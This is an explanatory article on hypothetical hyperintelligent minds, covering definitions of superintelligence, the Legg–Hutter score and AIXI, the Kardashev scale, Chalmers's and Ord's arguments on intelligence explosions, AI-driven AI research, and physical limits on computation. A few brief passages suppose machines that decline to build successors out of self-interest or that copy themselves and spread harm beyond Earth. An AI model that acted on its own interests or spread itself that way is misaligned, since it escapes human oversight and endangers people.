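# Hyperintelligent Minds: Whether They Could Exist, What They Might Solve, and the Dangers of Spreading Them Beyond Earth

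## What is meant by a hyperintelligent mind

A hyperintelligent mind is a hypothetical mind that far surpasses any person, or any large organised group of people, in nearly every kind of thinking. The gap is at least as wide as the one between people and other animals. No one has built or observed such a mind, so the literature consists mostly of philosophy, physics and the theory of computation, with some fiction. Writers usually picture a machine, because engineers can enlarge, speed up and copy machines in ways that biology does not allow for brains. But it need not be a machine. A society of minds so closely linked that it acted as one would also qualify.

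### A short history of the idea

Technical discussion usually starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that there would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as machines design better machines. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess about the later machines that ultraintelligent machines would design.

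The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined such a mind in more detail. His *Golem XIV*, complete in 1981, consists mainly of two lectures by a supercomputer of that name, which eventually leaves the human world without explanation. According to the mock instructions for visitors on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, the machine has neither personality nor character in any sense that people would intuitively grasp, though it may behave as if it had both, for reasons largely unknown to its hosts. A novel is not evidence, but Lem's adds to Good's definition of a machine that does what clever people do, only much better, by giving the machine a nature that people cannot infer from its behaviour.

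The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize "superintelligence", now the standard word. His essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), published five years before his book of the same name, applies the word to a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. He counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence, so a machine that excelled at calculation but did not understand people would not qualify. He also distinguished advantages of speed and memory from advantages of design. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but he thought better architectures and learning algorithms, which are harder to predict, might matter more.

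The word "hyperintelligence" appears in the subtitle of *Novacene* (2019), a late book by James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis that life and its surroundings together regulate the Earth's climate. In the book, Lovelock and Appleyard foresaw beings that emerge from existing AI systems, think 10,000 times faster than people and regard people much as people regard plants. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract published in Nautilus, Lovelock expected these beings to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than humans, and their world to be as hard for a person to comprehend as ours is for a dog. Speed can be measured, and at 10,000 times the human pace, a decade of thought would take under nine hours. But "millions of times more intelligent" has no unit, and Lovelock supplied none in that passage. A mind that was merely faster might also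 only reach the same thoughts sooner, which is why Bostrom's distinction matters.

### AGI, ASI and what lies above them

Good and Bostrom both compared the machines they described with individual people. This is a lower standard than it seems, because people working together can do many things that no individual can, such as build a particle accelerator. A machine could be better at physics than any living physicist and still be less capable than a well-run laboratory.

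*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not count as ASI because each surpasses people in only one domain. Millions of copies of one program working in parallel may count as a single ASI.

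Genewein and colleagues set the bar for ASI by imagining groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field. An ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison is fixed at 2010 because people with unlimited time and tools could match any machine by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, on which a system counts as ASI only if a large group of humans working with it would achieve virtually nothing more than it achieves alone. They set this test aside, partly because the phrase "human obsolescence" is misleading, since people would still have to use the machine to get results that people find worthwhile.

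ASI in this sense is the lower edge of hyperintelligence. There are no agreed levels above it, only the comparison with animals, which implies more than the ability to do a large quantity of human-style work. No number of chimpanzees, given any number of years, would produce a theory of prime numbers. No definition can settle whether a mind could surpass organised humanity in the same way, when humanity has writing, mathematics and computers to extend its reach.

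By late 2026 the evidence from real systems was uneven. Genewein and colleagues cited AI runs that had constructed a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch (many in a form that a computer can check), and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They judged the models of 2026 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

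### The Legg–Hutter score

A ladder whose rungs all refer to people gives little help with minds far above them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report, had earlier proposed a measure that makes no mention of humans. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns each part of it into mathematics. The result, the Legg–Hutter score, is

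Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum taken over all computable environments μ.

π stands for the agent, which here means any rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action. The agent may be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The symbol μ stands for an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal, so specifying an environment also specifies a task. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, while always guessing none, or always two, wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch guesses.

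V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment over the whole future. To keep this total finite without an arbitrary rule for discounting later rewards, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. They also require each environment to be computable, meaning that a computer could calculate the probabilities of its responses. The responses can still be random, as in a coin toss, where the odds are easy to compute.

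K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, a quantity known as Kolmogorov complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The sign Σ means that the weighted results are added up. An agent scores well if it learns to do many kinds of task, but gains almost nothing if it excels at one game and fails everywhere else.

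Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't sum to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their particular choice by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer is marked wrong on intelligence tests.

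### AIXI, the upper end of the scale

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI attains the maximum possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, each with the simplicity weight described above. After every observation it revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action that is likely to reveal something useful already has a high expected reward. A specialist can beat AIXI in the environment it specializes in, but no agent can do better on the weighted average across all environments, which is how the score is defined.

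No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, and that requires knowing what every shorter program would output, or whether it would run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. The score contains the same K, so it has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it, so a practical test is not straightforward to build. Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains.

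The score may not measure what matters in our world, because it averages over all computable tasks. Curing a disease on Earth is one task in one environment, and a mind could be excellent at it while doing poorly on the average. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and note that one could restrict the sum to tasks of present and future human interest. But a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and introduce strong assumptions about which tasks belong. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure description length. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible in the limit but may matter in practice.

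The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the weighting itself. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones, and they observe that simple and complex things, such as particles and galaxies, coexist throughout nature. Part of this objection goes too far, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so any set of weights with a finite total must eventually favour short descriptions over long ones. But Dominitz and Manski have a point about how steeply the weights should fall, since halving the weight with each additional bit rests on an appeal to simplicity that experience of the real world does not establish.

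The score is therefore poorly suited to ranking actual minds, but it gives a precise sense in which intelligence could continue well beyond the human level, towards an end point that machines can approach but never reach. Genewein and colleagues use it in this loose way and say they do not apply it literally.

### The Kardashev types

Power is much easier to measure than intelligence, and discussions of very large minds borrow a scale that ranks civilisations by how much power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised the scale in 1964 while estimating how strong a radio signal an extraterrestrial civilisation could send. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives Kardashev's figures alongside the evenly spaced ones used today, which go back to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

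| Type | Kardashev's description | Kardashev's figure (watts) | Evenly spaced figure (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | about the level of Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| II | the energy output of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| III | energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁶ |

Values between the types are calculated by subtracting 6 from the base-10 logarithm of the power in watts and dividing the result by 10. World energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which puts humanity at 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power, and Type II about five trillion times as much. By Kardashev's original figure, humanity has already passed Type I. The popular definition of Type I as all the power that a planet receives from its star came later, with the earliest known instance in 1994.

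A civilisation of a high type need not contain a great mind, since it could use the output of a star for heating and propulsion. Humanity devotes only a small share of its energy to machine computation. Gurses estimates that data centres accounted for about 0.7% of the world's energy supply in 2025. A civilisation's type limits the energy available to a mind, and physics determines how much thinking that energy can support.

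### The case as a chain

The case for taking hyperintelligent minds seriously rests on four linked claims: such minds are possible, they would solve problems that people cannot, they would spread beyond Earth, and their spread would carry dangers larger in scale than any confined to one planet.

People tend to find chains of claims like this more convincing than they should. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. The claims could also fail for unrelated reasons. A hyperintelligent mind might be physically possible but unable to do most of what people want from it because the problems are mathematically too hard. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, but they insist that an artificial superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. A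 mind might also be able to travel between stars but have no reason to do so.

The danger, however, does not depend on every earlier claim. A machine well short of hyperintelligence might spread and do harm across great distances if it could copy itself and travel, even if it never solved a problem that people had failed to solve.

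## How a mind could come to exceed the human one

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, roughly as people think better than other animals. Bostrom thought any one of these could eventually build the other two. The evidence for speed and numbers comes from what computers already do, while the case for higher quality depends on inferences about minds nobody has seen.

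### Speed

At Lovelock's figure of 10,000 times human speed, a mind would do ten years of thinking in 8 hours and 46 minutes. Everything outside it would seem slow. A five-second spoken question would feel like about 14 hours, and a laboratory culture that takes a week to grow would feel like a wait of about 190 years.

Such a mind would gain most in fields like mathematics and programming, where most of the work is thinking, and much less in fields that depend on experiments. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an experiment that no one can simulate accurately enough has to run at its own pace, and building things takes time too. It is also unclear how much speed alone would achieve, since it only gives the mind more time to think. A chemist who spent a decade in a library, without running an experiment or talking to a colleague, would accomplish less than a chemist normally does in that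 time.

### Numbers

Raising and educating a human expert takes more than twenty years, and much of what she knows dies with her. A digital mind can be copied onto a thousand computers as soon as they are available. Genewein and colleagues call this lossless replication. It covers the system's memory as well as its code, so every copy starts with everything the original had learned. An operator can also pause a copy, back it up, restore it, or move it to better hardware.

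Copies can also share experience directly. Training a neural network makes small adjustments to the strengths of its connections. Identical copies can average these adjustments, so that each learns from what all the others have encountered. People share knowledge more slowly, by putting it into speech or writing that others then have to interpret. Faster communication would also change how large organisations work. Human companies need layers of managers because no one can listen to ten thousand employees, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to all of them.

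Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these trends multiply the effective supply of computation by about 11 a year, a figure the researchers round down to 10. Ten years of such growth would multiply the supply by ten billion. For every copy of a model that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people on Earth. This assumes that all three trends last for a decade and that newer models do not use up the gain by needing far more computation.

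Ten billion copies of one mind might also all make the same mistake. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Specialisation in present AI groups is often superficial, since the specialists may be one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether groups of near-identical systems can gain much from cooperation. But copies need not stay identical. A developer could give one copy many simulated lifetimes of experience in surgery and another as many in contract law, then copy each specialist as often as there is work for it.

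Speed and numbers may be enough for artificial superintelligence, which only has to outperform large groups of human experts. Billions of human-level systems, each running hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person, would very likely qualify. But if there are problems that no amount of human-style thought could solve, solving them would require a higher quality of thought.

### Whether better minds are possible

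The usual argument for higher quality compares humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. Yet people, unlike chimpanzees, have built telescopes and proved theorems. If such a modest change in the brain made such a big difference, another modest change might produce a mind that exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

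This is a single case, which cannot establish a trend. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the brain. People have become far more capable over the past few thousand years with little change in their brains, because they accumulated writing, tools and methods and divided the work among themselves. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the relevant books. The change in the brain may have mattered mainly because it made this accumulation possible. In that case our ancestors crossed a threshold, and there may not be another above it, which is roughly what the physicist David Deutsch believes. The chimpanzee argument does show that ability need not rise in proportion to brain size, but it is weak evidence about minds beyond ours.

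A better argument is that evolution built the human brain under restrictions that an engineer would not have. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce. These brains had to run on about 20 watts and fit in a skull that could pass through a birth canal, and evolution made them out of slow cells by modifying earlier brains. Bostrom added that humans were the first species on Earth to develop advanced technology, and probably did so soon after becoming just clever enough, so we should expect to be near the bottom of the range of minds that can do it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, likewise thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

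The human brain might still be a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers thought this unlikely to stop progress, because a mind can vary in so many ways that some path upwards probably exists, and because designers can jump straight to a design that evolution could reach only by small steps. This argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how far minds could surpass ours. It would hold equally well if the limit were 20% above the best human thinker or a million times higher.

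Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to ranking minds on a scale with mice near the bottom and machines at the top. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly is right that no single number captures what minds can do, so "a million times more intelligent" is not a meaningful claim. But a mind that does better than another at every task anyone cares about is ahead however the tasks are weighted, so some comparisons don't need a single number.

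Chalmers had already shown how to argue for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". Suppose that systems with more of some ability, such as programming, can build systems with even more of it, and that people can build a system better at it than they are. Then that ability will grow with each generation of systems. Anything that depends on it closely enough will grow too, perhaps including the ability to do science. Chalmers conceded that which abilities would rise together is a substantive question, and he found a connection with science more plausible than one with happiness. Kelly's objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it is a good reason to ask which abilities would grow.

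### Chalmers's argument

Good had claimed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers broke this reasoning into premises so that a sceptic would have to say which one is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

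1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the claim is more cautious than most predictions of this kind.

Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or machines that can build intelligent systems from doing so, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because the argument would prove nothing if anything that prevented AI++ counted as a defeater. Chalmers considered motives the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to continue, and so might the machines, if they concluded that building a successor was against their interests.

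Chalmers gave two arguments for the premise that people will build AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle deny that a simulated brain would understand anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but Genewein and colleagues now think it may come within a decade.

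The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers distinguished methods that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems from methods that can't. Human reproduction is of the second kind, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may be too, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He thought machine learning could be improved, and events since 2010 support him. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and their performance has often improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power, more data and larger models. This improvement could still slow down. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade.

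The argument depends most on its third premise, that AI+ leads to AI++. This premise relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. Machines design better machines in both cases, as Good's premise requires, but only the first case is an explosion.

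Chalmers acknowledged that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle built into the process, but argued that small differences in ability can make large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, where an average person would have designed nothing significant. The example is not very convincing, because several other people were close to the same ideas at the time, and one invention, however important, is weak evidence about whether the next would have come as easily.

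The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim of sustained acceleration needs strong evidence, and that what we know about research is mostly evidence against it. Good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and progress on one part of a problem tends to stall when another part has not improved. One reply is that an intelligence explosion would also supply more and better researchers, but they would have to arrive fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

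### The mathematics of an explosion

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies these rates in their simplest form. Let A be the capability of the best AI system. The equation

dA/dt = f(A)

says that the speed at which capability rises depends on the level it has already reached. If f(A) is simply proportional to A, capability grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals.

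Economists usually assume that f(A) is A raised to some power. If the power is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If it is even slightly above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the family. To find out when A becomes infinite, consider how long each small step takes. At a speed of f(A), a step of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ therefore takes

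t* = ∫ dA/f(A), integrated from A₀ to infinity.

If this total is finite and f(A) stays positive as A grows, capability becomes infinite at time t*. If the total is infinite, capability never becomes infinite. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 2, the total is one half, so the singularity arrives after half a unit of time.

Now take f(A) = A log A, which also outpaces exponential growth. The integral is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. The growth is still spectacular. From a starting level of 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Several other cases show where the boundary lies:

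| f(A) | Growth of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | linear | no |
| √A | quadratic | no |
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | double exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | faster than any hyperbola | yes |
| A² | hyperbolic | yes |

In Ord's example of how A log A could arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as that number grows, in proportion to its logarithm. He concedes that the range of equations between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that minor inefficiencies could easily push a real process out of it.

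The equation also allows for Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find. A standard model from the economist Charles Jones gives the rate of progress as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If L stays fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect. But if AI systems do the research, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, then L rises in proportion to A for a given stock of computers. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. So an explosion is not ruled out just because ideas get harder to find.

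In this version, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let a laboratory run a thousand times as many copies of the same mind, or perhaps run the same mind faster. Ord calls this a labour explosion. It leads to speed and collective superintelligence, but to higher quality only if the copies, working as researchers, find out how to build a better mind.

### Why the length of each round matters

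AI systems improve in separate rounds, not continuously. Someone has to design, train and test each successor before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round ever takes less than a month, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large the gains are.

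A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined artificial researchers who keep doubling the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and the infinite series ends after four years. Ord proves that a singularity requires only that the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

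Even extraordinary gains in each round don't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding only 1/n to A in each round is enough for a singularity.

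Ord doesn't expect anyone to reach infinity, and he thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement could become arbitrarily short. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, and designing a better way to train a model may take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that affects only a small part of what it can do, so the gains would probably soon run out. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI takes over the work and the rounds shorten, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

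The middle of this process could still be very fast. If each round improves capability by half, yearly rounds would multiply capability by 1.5 in a year, while monthly rounds would multiply it by about 130. Physical limits might eventually stop the intelligence explosion, but it could also level off well below them, and far short of hyperintelligence, because of the kind of chip or neural network it started with or a lack of suitable training data.

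### AI research done by AI

By September 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work in AI research, and economists had begun to measure the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in other inputs, such as researchers or computers. In their basic calculation, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

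- the return on research, or how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort;
- how much more effective research becomes as AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes as its algorithms improve.

They put the return on research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent improving them have each been growing about threefold a year. They use a value of about 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision.

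On these numbers, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that it has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out an acceleration in the near future. The inputs are very uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

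The effect on researchers' productivity is even harder to measure. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of roughly 4. Both figures are people's own estimates of the total effect of using AI, whereas the calculation requires the effect of each additional point of capability. In tests of research skill, AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but they often fail at complex debugging.

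There are also signs of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If experiments take up most of the computers, adding a million AI researchers would mainly lengthen the wait to use them. AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and that AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost quickly falls by nearly half, then stalls until someone improves the other process.

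A short burst of rapid AI progress is easy to mistake for an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. It can also become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies learn from one another's improvements, this can happen across the industry as a whole even though it hasn't happened within any single company. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can never settle whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on all future growth. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

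The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this would transform the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades because people and institutions had to learn how to use them. The economic evidence so far supports their view. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

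However, AI research could accelerate inside laboratories even if the rest of society adopts AI slowly. The feedback depends on AI being good at AI research, so it can continue while hospitals and law firms work much as before, provided that the laboratories can pay for their computers. Progress could also be fast without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the rest of society would take much longer than a year to absorb that progress.

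## How much thinking matter and energy allow

Computers run on matter and energy, so physics limits how little heat they can give off, how fast they can work and how much they can store. These limits apply to any design, including those no one yet knows how to build. The limits are measured in operations, which are simple steps such as flipping or erasing a bit. How much intelligence a given number of operations would produce is a separate and harder question.

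### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this must give off heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the laws of physics never merge two different microscopic states into one, so the erased value has to go somewhere. If it passes into the random motion of molecules, it adds to their entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and the computer gives off heat.

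The limit applies only to erasing information, not to all computing. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because flipping it again restores it. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that it can undo. Such a computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting state, which in principle recovers almost all the energy. But real computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the wrong value. Even a reversible computer would therefore give off some heat, and it would give off more if it made more errors.

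Refrigeration doesn't get around the limit. Pumping heat from a cold chip to a warm radiator takes work, and Gurses points out that this work cancels the energy saved by running the chip cold, so T must be the temperature at which the heat finally leaves the system. Experimenters have come close to the limit by slowly moving a microscopic bead into one of two wells. Commercial chips are much further from it. By the figure Gurses uses, a high-performance logic gate of 2023 consumed about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, some 230,000 times the limit at 300 K.

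### Limits on speed and storage

A computer completes a step when one physical state has changed into another that is fully distinguishable from it. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

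operations per second. E is the energy that the computer contains, including the energy locked up in its mass, and a reversible computer can use the same energy again for its next step. So this formula limits how fast a machine can run, while Landauer's limits how much it can erase with a given supply of power. Dividing up the work doesn't raise the total. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each one runs at a thousandth of the speed.

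Storage depends on how many distinguishable states a system has, since n bits need 2ⁿ of them. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. Both more energy and more room raise the limit. Black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, but ordinary matter falls far short of it.

### One kilogram of matter

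Lloyd applied these limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The Bekenstein bound for a one-litre sphere of this mass is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd's estimate of the laptop's memory is much lower, at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, because he counted only the states the energy could occupy in that volume as hot radiation.

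To run at this limit, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would be at about 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors, and Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to pass through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

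Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would leave its computing speed unchanged but cut its memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. The hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations, and physicists don't know whether anyone could read an answer from its radiation.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit that changed 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second without exploding. But reading just a hundredth of its memory at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

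Almost all of these operations would also have to be reversible. If each one erased a bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 240 times the power Earth absorbs from the Sun. Unless engineers learn to build nearly perfect reversible computers, the practical limit on a very large machine will be how much heat it can shed.

### A computer powered by a star

The largest steady source of power near the Earth is the Sun, which radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with enough structures to capture most of the light. Such a cloud of separate collectors is now called a Dyson swarm. If a swarm around the Sun spent all its power on erasing bits at the Landauer limit and 300 K, it could perform

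3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷

erasures per second.

Robert Bradbury, who devised the Matrioshka brain in the 1990s, assumed much less efficient hardware. His design is a set of Dyson swarms nested like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. At 10²⁶ watts and 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, it would perform 10⁴² operations per second, about one hundred-thousandth of the Landauer figure.

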